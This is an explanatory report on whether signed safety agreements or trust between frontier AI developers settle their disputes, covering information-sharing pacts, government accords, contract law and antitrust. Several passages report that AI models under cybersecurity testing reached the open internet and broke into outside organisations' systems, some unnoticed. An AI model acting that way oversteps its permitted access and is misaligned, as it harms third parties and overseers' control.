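# Signed safety agreements and trust between frontier AI developers: which decides disputes

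## What counts as an agreement, as trust and as a dispute

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with such models, names five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (some reports call the last SpaceXAI or SpaceX). They compete hard for customers, engineers and investors, but they have also made promises about safety, some in writing and some through habit. Companies that make promises eventually disagree about them, and it is not obvious whether such disputes are decided by the text the companies signed or by what they have come to expect of each other.

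### Why rivals tell each other anything

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of wording such a request so that the model complies. Because companies build their models by similar methods, a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one organisation discovers a failure or attack, others often don't learn of it until it happens again. The leaders from industry, government and civil society consulted for the paper ranked better sharing of this information second in importance among the listed security priorities.

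On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the open internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, the earliest from April, as Hamit (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration involving its testing partner Irregular (Gekker's employer) had left access open. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins. The error had gone undetected for months and came to light within three days of OpenAI's announcement. This shows that a warning from one developer can be useful to another. But OpenAI made its announcement publicly, so the episode doesn't show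 that an agreement between the companies would have brought the warning sooner.

An accident at one developer also harms its rivals. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing*, expected the second disclosure to strengthen calls for safeguards and for ways to slow AI development, because the problem was clearly not confined to one company. By October, the public and politicians no longer judged the companies separately, and the Associated Press, in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), used the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as the reference point for dating Anthropic's later incidents.

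Companies still have reasons not to tell each other about flaws. Describing a flaw can reveal how a company builds its models, and a company may gain customers when a rival is embarrassed. US antitrust law also forbids competitors to restrain competition by agreement, and Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an investigation may deter companies from safety work that a court would probably have allowed.

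### Five forms a promise can take

Companies can make promises directly to each other in a contract. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit founded in 2023, signed an agreement to share information about threats to their models and dangers from them. How much they promised depends on the wording, however. The FMF's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, describes the agreement as voluntary and as something that "enables" members to share, which is wording that permits sharing rather than requiring it. An agreement is a binding contract only if a court or arbitrator would enforce it by ordering performance or damages. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still negotiating such a contract in September 2026. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns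 grow*, each company would test the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and keep none of the data.

A parallel pledge looks similar because several companies sign the same text, but they make the promise to a government. The example is the White House Accord, a one-page document on safety controls that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. If one signatory neglects its audits, the others can complain, but it is hard to see what claim they would have against it.

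Companies also publish their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out a weakness of such policies, which is that the company writes them alone and can rewrite them alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares these policies and gives xAI 25% for its promises to share information with industry peers and governments, largely because xAI wrote only that it "may" do so. The passages behind that score mention outside testers, government agencies and police, but not rival developers.

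OpenAI's Charter goes further than most policies, at least on paper. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. Felstead points out that the Charter doesn't define such a project or say how close it must be, so a rival that believed it qualified would have very little to hold OpenAI to.

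Commercial terms of use are contracts that customers accept when they open an account, and a rival who buys access to a model accepts them too. They matter between developers mainly because of adversarial distillation, which means training a model on large numbers of answers taken from a rival's model against the rival's terms. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described how the three American companies were pooling information to detect it. They were using their arrangement within the FMF to protect their terms of use.

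The last category is unwritten understandings. These leave few traces, and the best public example is imperfect. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions trial briefings that took place before the agreement. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks and OpenAI had published reports on threats, and the FMF had helped to notify researchers at the other firms. Because the FMF acted as an intermediary, this was more organised than a telephone call between two engineers who know each other, though such calls presumably happen too.

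### Trust, and contracts that no court enforces

Trust is the expectation, built mainly on past conduct, that another party will cooperate even when it could gain by not doing so. If a developer expects a rival to keep a secret only because the rival would owe it ten million dollars for a leak, the developer is relying on a court rather than trust. The developer has grounds for trust if the rival has kept twenty earlier secrets that it could have exploited at no risk.

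A relational contract is an understanding, written or not, that the parties keep because they value their future dealings and not because a court would enforce it. It is not a sixth form of promise, since any of the five can work this way. The FMF agreement might be a signed document on its face and a relational contract in practice, if members who took information and gave none found that their colleagues had less to tell them next time. (Game theory treats this as a game that the same players repeat.)

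Trust is a belief that one company can hold about another, and it can be mistaken. A relational contract requires both companies to take part, and both must have something to lose. A company that is about to pull far ahead of its rivals, or to leave the market, may have a spotless record and still have little reason to keep cooperating.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) calls information sharing "heavily trust-dependent". It lists fears of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. Only competitive disadvantage necessarily involves other companies, so a developer could trust its rivals completely and still stay silent for fear of a regulator.

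Documents can also help build trust, even if no court would ever enforce them. Gekker and colleagues expect companies to trust a sharing body more if it handles sensitive disclosures predictably and applies its rules consistently. Both are easier with written rules, which can therefore help the body build a record that companies can later trust.

### What the companies can fall out over

The same brief separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers and others so that everyone learns before something goes wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event crosses a set threshold, usually because a law or order requires it. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage, led by the affected company. Anthropic was engaged in incident response when it halted its cybersecurity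 tests in July 2026 and contacted the organisations its models had broken into. Its public appeal to other laboratories to check their own test runs was closer to information sharing.

Disputes between developers arise mostly over sharing information, because a company owes its reports to a government and handles most of its response internally. The boundary between sharing and reporting still matters to developers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. Its members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties, but the incentive to limit sharing is still real.

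Disputes come in four types. In the simplest, one company withholds information that another thinks it should have had. The dispute then depends on whether the first company had a duty to share the information, and by when. Terms like "may" and "enables" give such a complaint little support because they don't require anyone to share.

A company may also misuse what it received. The FMF agreement permits use only for safety and security purposes. For example, one member might describe a dangerous skill its model has acquired so that others can test for it, and a recipient might use the description to train its own model in that skill. The sender would find this very hard to detect, since the misuse happens inside the recipient's laboratory and may look like safety research from outside.

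A dispute can also arise when a company breaks a shared safety standard. Felstead discusses a scheme, proposed by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers would agree to pause certain work whenever one company's model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and to resume only after meeting safety thresholds. A developer that kept training during the pause would be in breach. It would probably reply that the model had not really failed, so the dispute would be about the test as much as the promise.

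Finally, a company may accuse a rival of unsafe conduct. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, by mutual consent, each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models. The exercise shows how a developer might obtain damaging evidence about a competitor. Such an accusation is hard to judge because the accuser stands to gain from it, and the accused may have acted dangerously without breaking any promise.

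### When an agreement or a relationship governs

An agreement or a relationship governs a dispute if and only if the parties appeal to it, it changes the outcome, and breaking it has negative consequences. Appealing to it is not enough, because companies can quote a document at each other and then do what they would have done anyway.

To illustrate the test, suppose company A learns of a jailbreak that also works on company B's model. A fixes its own model immediately but doesn't tell B for three weeks. Gekker and colleagues note that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months, so three weeks is a long delay. In the meantime, strangers have used the jailbreak on B's model, and B is angry. The case could continue in four ways.

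| What happens next | What B appeals to | What changes the outcome | What makes the breach costly | What governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B cites a clause that allows A 72 hours, and an arbitrator orders A to pay for the damage | The agreement | The agreement | The agreement | The agreement |
| B's head of security reminds A's of the prompt warnings B has always sent; A hands over all it knows, and B is slower with its next warning | Past dealings | Past dealings | The loss of early warnings | The relationship |
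| B cites the 72-hour clause by telephone; nobody would sue, but A gives way because it wants B's next warning | The agreement | Both | The loss of early warnings | Both together |
| B complains, A replies that the agreement only permits sharing, and nothing changes | The agreement | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |

In the third row, both the document and the relationship mattered. The document defined "late", which a general sense of good faith might never have done, and the relationship supplied the penalty. Anyone who looked only at the telephone call or only at the penalty would credit one and miss the other.

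A could respond that it didn't know the jailbreak worked on B's model until it tried it, or that its lawyers took most of the three weeks to approve the message. Both defences concern whether A broke a promise at all, which is hard to tell if the agreement sets no deadline. The FMF's announcements about its own agreement don't mention one.

The second part of the test, whether the agreement changed the outcome, is the hardest to check from outside. An appeal leaves letters or public statements, and a cost sometimes shows up as a payment or a broken-off partnership. But checking the second part requires knowing what A would have done without the agreement. A might have apologised and handed over its files merely to keep the story out of the newspapers. The best available evidence is usually a comparison with similar disputes in which the companies had no agreement, and there are few of those.

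A document can fail this test and still be worth signing, because it can prevent a dispute without governing one. Without an agreement, an engineer at A who wants to warn B must ask A's lawyers whether competitors may exchange such information at all, and a cautious lawyer will take time to answer. If an agreement lists what staff may send and to whom, the same lawyer can approve the warning in an afternoon, so B gets it and no dispute arises.

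The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) seems to have had this use in mind. It says that it worked with its members' experts and counsel to define what they would share and to establish "necessary legal protections". Putting things in writing may have a further advantage. Felstead notes that a US statute under which courts treat joint research more leniently applies to companies "making or performing a contract". *AI Integrity*, however, argues that the FMF agreement lacks the legal protections that companies need before they share sensitive competitive information, and proposes that the government grant them explicitly.

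In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. This is the organisation's own account, and it concerns information that companies were willing to share, so it doesn't show what would happen if a member preferred to withhold information.

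## What the signed documents say and what has been done under them

A document must cover eight points to settle a dispute. It must identify the parties, say whether they have a duty to act or only permission, and name the event that triggers any duty, such as the discovery of a jailbreak. It also needs confidentiality rules that limit what a company may do with what it learns. The parties need a way to check on each other, a person or body to decide when they disagree, and a remedy, such as damages, for a company harmed by a breach. Finally, exit terms set out how a company may leave and what it still owes afterwards. Lawyers routinely write most of these into ordinary supply contracts. The published AI safety documents cover the parties and the subject matter fairly well but very little else.

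### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The FMF announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, after about a year of preparation. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given by the FMF's executive director to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, lists the organisation's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which builds frontier models, and the chipmaker Nvidia are not on the list.

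The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Information about threats covers who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how. Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, attacking computer systems or operating autonomously.

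A company loses little by reporting a threat, since the attacker is usually a common enemy. Reporting a dangerous capability does it more harm, because competitors learn how far its research has got. If members ever have a dispute over something that one of them held back, it will most likely be about a capability.

The Frontier Model Forum limits its information exchange to members and to major risks to national security and public safety. Poor tax advice from a rival's chatbot, for example, would fall outside its scope. Even when a risk is within scope, members are apparently free not to report it, since Meserole told Congress that they were party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement".

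Voluntary sharing can still come with binding conditions. A member might be free to keep a jailbreak to itself but strictly bound to keep secret any that it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 suggests as much, describing legal and technical arrangements that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. If the agreement contains any duty that a court would enforce, it probably falls on the recipient.

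This remains a guess, because the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) describes the agreement without reproducing it. Its web page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists the announcement, the progress update and a later issue brief, but not the agreement. In testimony to Congress, Meserole also referred legislators to the progress update for details. Any terms on disputes are therefore unknown. The members may have agreed to arbitration, to an informal conversation with the executive director, or to no process at all.

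The FMF says that by February 2026 members had used the channel to share improved safety protocols as well as flaws and jailbreaks. The FMF had also used it to prepare guidance and test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack, such as a question about how a virus spreads. The FMF did not publish the number of reports or break them down by member, so two companies could be supplying nearly everything, or all six could be contributing equally.

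The FMF also plans to try out voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels to governments and the rest of the industry. It wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish and to align its procedures with those for incident reporting. xAI is an obvious candidate for the trial, though the FMF named no company. An outsider would presumably have to accept some confidentiality terms before members told it anything, and it would lack the members' record of past dealings with each other.

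In testimony to Congress, Meserole describes that record as valuable and urges policymakers to strengthen existing channels, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster and more effective than founding new institutions. Meserole was defending the FMF's own channel, so this is weak evidence that trust matters more than the agreement's text. Even so, Meserole heads the organisation behind the agreement and recommended it partly for the relationships around it.

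### Sharing information about distillation

The best-documented use of the FMF channel concerns adversarial distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported it on 6 April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times.

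In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies copied US models through requests spread over many providers and access routes so that no single point of detection would reveal the whole campaign. An American developer looking only at its own traffic might see a few thousand odd accounts, so it makes sense for developers to pool information, which gives them a better chance of recognising the same customer.

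The agencies also listed variants of Grok among the targets. Its developer, xAI, was not among the members Meserole had listed in June. The limit to members harms everyone when an attacker also targets companies outside the group.

It isn't obvious that distillation belongs within the agreement. It fits the category of threats if access that breaks the terms of use counts as unauthorised access. But the FMF said in 2025 that it had confined sharing to key risks to national security and public safety, and copying is also a commercial problem. US officials have estimated that it costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an anonymous source in the Hindustan Times' report. Meserole answered that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, so anyone can misuse the copy if its makers release it openly. This argument is reasonable, and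 it also coincides with the members' financial interest.

Meserole also asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation. Some members had evidently gone ahead with sharing without waiting for the guidance. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill that would reduce the antitrust risk.

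The episode shows that fierce competitors can use the channel when they face a common opponent. It doesn't test what happens when they oppose each other, because no member had to give up an advantage to another and the accused companies had never signed the agreement.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Companies had made a broader promise to share information two years before the FMF agreement. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the request of the Biden administration. In the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments, civil society, and academia", including information on good safety practices and attempts to get around safeguards.

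The fact sheet's wording sounds like a duty, unlike the FMF's. The three-page document behind it is softer, because in it the companies undertake to work toward information sharing and to establish or join a forum for it. Neither version sets a deadline, so a company that told its rivals about a jailbreak after six months could say that it had shared the information.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

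In the most thorough compliance study so far, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and searched for evidence that each company had met each indicator, which gave 480 judgements. They accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

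The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta both reached 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there. (The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the scores of the individual companies fit the lower figure.)

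The results on information sharing bear most directly on relations between developers:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the easiest indicator because they had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body convened by a government agency. Wang and colleagues gave no further credit for that membership because it was unclear whether members exchanged information about risks there. Seven companies earned credit for belonging to a forum where members did exchange such information, largely through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with government, under memoranda that let the US AI Safety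 Institute test their models directly.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company that warns a rival about a jailbreak has good reason not to announce it, so the study probably underrates private sharing. Its evidence also stops three months before FMF members signed their agreement, so it can't show whether that agreement helped.

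FMF members averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies, probably because the members are the companies whose business is building large models, and they had safety teams and published safety documents before they joined. Membership did earn some points directly, but each indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so even two of them explain less than a fifth of the gap. Companies that signed in July 2023 also averaged more than those that signed in September, 69% against 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar reason, that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

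The same problem affects all the scores, since a high score shows that a company does what it promised but not that the promise is the reason. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards companies for doing that anyway. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to show whether the commitments changed anything.

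The scorers initially disagreed in 117 of the 480 cases, almost a quarter, and a main reason was the ambiguity of the wording. They were colleagues using the same documents, with nothing to gain from either answer. Two rival companies arguing about whether one of them had "empowered" its safety team would hardly agree more often, and the commitments named nobody to settle the dispute. The White House had not even set up a mechanism to monitor compliance.

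### Seoul, and a complaint against Google

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that threshold. If a company couldn't keep a model below the threshold, it was not to develop or deploy that model.

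That promise is much more demanding than anything in the 2023 text, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They agreed to work toward a set of good practices that includes sharing information.

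In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of that month. In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments.

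Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. In the spring it had explained the missing card by calling the March version an experimental release. The dispute was therefore over whether a model is "deployed" when anyone can use it or only when its developer declares it finished. The parliamentarians had the stronger argument, at least in common-sense terms, because a dangerous model doesn't become safer when its developer labels it experimental. But they had no one to appeal to, since the commitments name no interpreter.

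This agreement did not meet the test for governing a dispute. The critics appealed to its text, but Google conceded nothing, and it had published its documents months before the letter. Criticism in the spring may have hurried Google along, though it had said it would publish a card when the model left its experimental phase. The breach, if it was one, brought Google some bad publicity. The complaint came from politicians and campaigners. The other signatories, who had made the same promise and had to do the work of keeping it, did not join the letter. A competitor that protested might have drawn attention to its own late or missing documents.

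### The White House Accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appears to have started the Accord. According to Semafor, as cited in NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the major companies could all accept. Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang helped bring in the others, so on this account the companies wrote the standards they agreed to be judged by.

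Trump signed the final text together with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the FMF, whereas Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but are not on Meserole's list of members. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are party to both documents. None of those four could rely on the FMF agreement in a complaint against xAI, or on the Accord in a complaint against Microsoft.

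The Accord consists mainly of four layers of control, which the companies are to build one on top of another:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are supposed to stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
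- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Infosecurity Magazine connected the clause about hacking to the recent break-ins during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a testing incident that Meta disclosed.

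The accord's wording varies in how firmly it binds the companies. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that under the accord the companies "should" implement the four layers. Near the end, however, the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes the layers as mandatory. If a signatory skipped its audit, both the company and its critics could therefore quote the accord in support of their position.

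The choice of verb makes little legal difference, because a breach has no consequences. *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis in the National Law Review, finds no penalty, supervising agency or certification system. The Accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or what tests to run, and the companies don't have to publish the results. The board committee receives the reports, but the text doesn't specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

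All four layers concern a company's relations with its own staff, its own board and an auditor it pays. The opening statement likewise declares every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". The signatories' only promise involving each other is to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices as models improve. No company has to share information about its own failures at those meetings. The agreement is weaker than the 2023 promises on information sharing, but more specific about audits.

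NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form or had promised them before. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had already committed to independent evaluators. If those two have auditors in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the Accord contributed.

The government has since added some of what the text lacked. Trump had spoken of a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's AI task force began work in October, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on dates.

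By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how and when it will put its technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is again weaker. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by that same day to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

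Even so, the dates are an improvement. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has "robust" controls, but can ask on 1 January 2027 whether it has hired an auditor and expect a yes or no. The dates also give the companies a reason to worry about displeasing the administration, which may matter more than a damages clause to firms that depend on federal contracts and permits. That pressure comes from the government, though, and the Accord gives Anthropic no new power to make Meta do anything.

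### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that shares its values. Unlike the other texts, this promise comes from only one company. OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of work on human-level AI would become a race with no time for precautions. The Charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

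No other developer promised anything in return, so a rival can't claim that it made concessions in exchange for the pledge. A rival also has no say in whether it counts as safety-conscious. OpenAI would make that judgement when it had the most to lose by saying yes. Felstead was still discussing the clause as an OpenAI commitment in 2025, but OpenAI can remove it on its own, as easily as it can rewrite its safety policy.

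Suppose Anthropic announced next year that it was eighteen months from human-level AI and asked OpenAI to stand down. OpenAI could dispute the forecast, say that Anthropic didn't share its values, or offer a partnership on terms Anthropic would never accept, all without violating the Charter. The clause might still influence OpenAI's employees, some of whom presumably joined because of it, but that would be a matter between the company and its staff.

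### The documents compared

| | FMF agreement (2025) | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) | OpenAI Charter (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | FMF member companies | 16 companies, towards the US government | 16 companies at first, towards the UK and South Korea | Six companies and the US president | OpenAI alone |
| Duty or permission to share | Permission, by the FMF's description | Promise to share, or to work toward it | Promise to work toward it | None; promise to meet regularly | None; promise to assist a rival |
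| Trigger | Not public | None | Risk thresholds that each company sets | None; some deadlines added later | A rival comes close to human-level AI |
| Confidentiality | Exchanges are confidential; terms not public | No terms | Exception for sensitive information | No duty to publish audits | No terms |
| Means of checking | Not public | None | Companies' own publications | Auditor hired by the company; its own board | None |
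| Who decides disputes | Not public | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Remedy | Not public | None | None | None | None |
| Exit | Not public | Lasts until regulation replaces it; no procedure | No terms | No terms | OpenAI can rewrite it |

None of the four published texts names a person or body to settle disputes between signatories. The omission is understandable. The companies made three of these promises with governments present and the fourth to the public, so another developer was never the natural complainant. A procedure for disputes between companies would also have required them to define a breach, giving them reason to argue over every verb. Vague wording probably allowed groups of six or sixteen companies to agree on a single text.

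The FMF agreement is the only document that might contain such a procedure, because it is the only one that the companies made with each other and had their own lawyers negotiate. As described, however, it also gives members the most freedom not to share information. Even a well-drafted arbitration clause would be of little use to a member complaining that a rival had withheld something it was never obliged to share. The clause could help far more if a recipient had misused information that it had accepted on conditions.

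The gap may not last, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body will eventually have to judge whether a member has met its standards, and its founders will then have to decide whether that judgment binds the member.

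## Whether the law would enforce such agreements or forbid them

A US court may refuse to enforce a promise in a safety agreement because it is too vague or informal, and US antitrust law may forbid a promise that restrains competition too much. A confidentiality clause probably avoids both problems, but a promise by rivals to slow down together could have both.

### What turns a promise into a contract

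Contract law varies a little between states, but the main requirements are the same. One party must make an offer and another must accept it. Each must give or promise something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The terms must be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. The parties must also appear to be making a legal commitment, not just stating good intentions.

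Offer and acceptance are hard to find in the White House Accord because each company promised only to put its own controls in order. If Anthropic hired an auditor and Meta didn't, Anthropic would have to show that Meta had made its promise to Anthropic and not only to the government or the public. Offer and acceptance are clearer in a confidentiality clause, where one company offers information on condition that the other keeps it secret, and the other accepts by signing.

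Consideration is easy to supply, because one promise can be consideration for another and courts rarely ask whether the bargain was fair. The Accord's signatories could argue that each promised because the others did, but they would need evidence of such a bargain. In a confidentiality agreement, the information shared is itself consideration. But a company whose agreement provides only that it "may" share what it likes has promised nothing. Lawyers call this an illusory promise, and a rival can't sue the company for staying silent.

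Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A small developer that cancelled a training run because OpenAI's Charter promised assistance might try this argument. It would have to convince a judge that relying on such a vague text was reasonable, and it seems unlikely to succeed.

Most voluntary pledges are also too vague for a court to enforce, though the Accord's later deadline for hiring an auditor might be definite enough. Confidentiality terms are clearer, at least in obvious cases such as passing a rival's report to a journalist.

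Under US law, parties can form a contract without having thought about lawsuits, but signs that they meant no legal obligation can prevent one. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the Accord's commitments voluntary, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A company trying to escape the Accord would cite this and Trump's phrase "morally binding" as such signs. By contrast, companies routinely sign confidentiality agreements and expect courts to enforce them.

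### Why a company with a good claim might not sue

In the earlier example, company A waits three weeks to tell company B about a jailbreak. If a binding contract had required a warning within 72 hours, B could easily prove the breach. Proving damages would be harder, because they are supposed to put B in the position it would have been in if A had kept its promise. B would have to show that it would have fixed its model in time and that the attackers wouldn't have found another jailbreak. It would also have to prove the amount of its loss with reasonable certainty, which would be difficult because customers who left during those three weeks may have left over the price.

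The worst harm may fall on a third party, such as a hospital whose network the attackers broke into using B's model. B could recover that loss from A only to the extent that the hospital made B pay, and only if A should have foreseen it when signing. In a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything A owns.

The companies can write into the agreement a sum owed for a breach, which a court will enforce if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. If a rival has misused confidential information, a judge can also order it to stop, though the order is more useful if it comes before the rival trains a model on the information.

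Suing has its own drawbacks. Each side in a US lawsuit can demand the other's internal documents, so B would probably have to reveal how it handles jailbreaks. Other companies might also send B fewer warnings. Some potential opponents also have investment ties. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Arbitration would keep the documents private, but it wouldn't repair the relationship between the companies.

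A company suing to enforce a joint slowdown would have to state in its complaint that competitors had agreed to limit their products, which is what a customer would need to prove in an antitrust suit. The competitor it sued could reply that the agreement was illegal, and courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so the courts read the act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for companies considering a joint slowdown, explains how courts decide which restraints are unreasonable.

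Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without studying their effects. These include price fixing, dividing up customers, rigging bids and bare limits on output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendants then show its benefits, and the plaintiff can answer that the defendants could have achieved the same benefits with less harm.

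Which of these rules a court applies will usually decide a case about pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress. Holland & Knight expect a court to view an agreement to slow capabilities collectively very differently from an agreement to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The first resembles an output limit, while the second leaves the companies competing.

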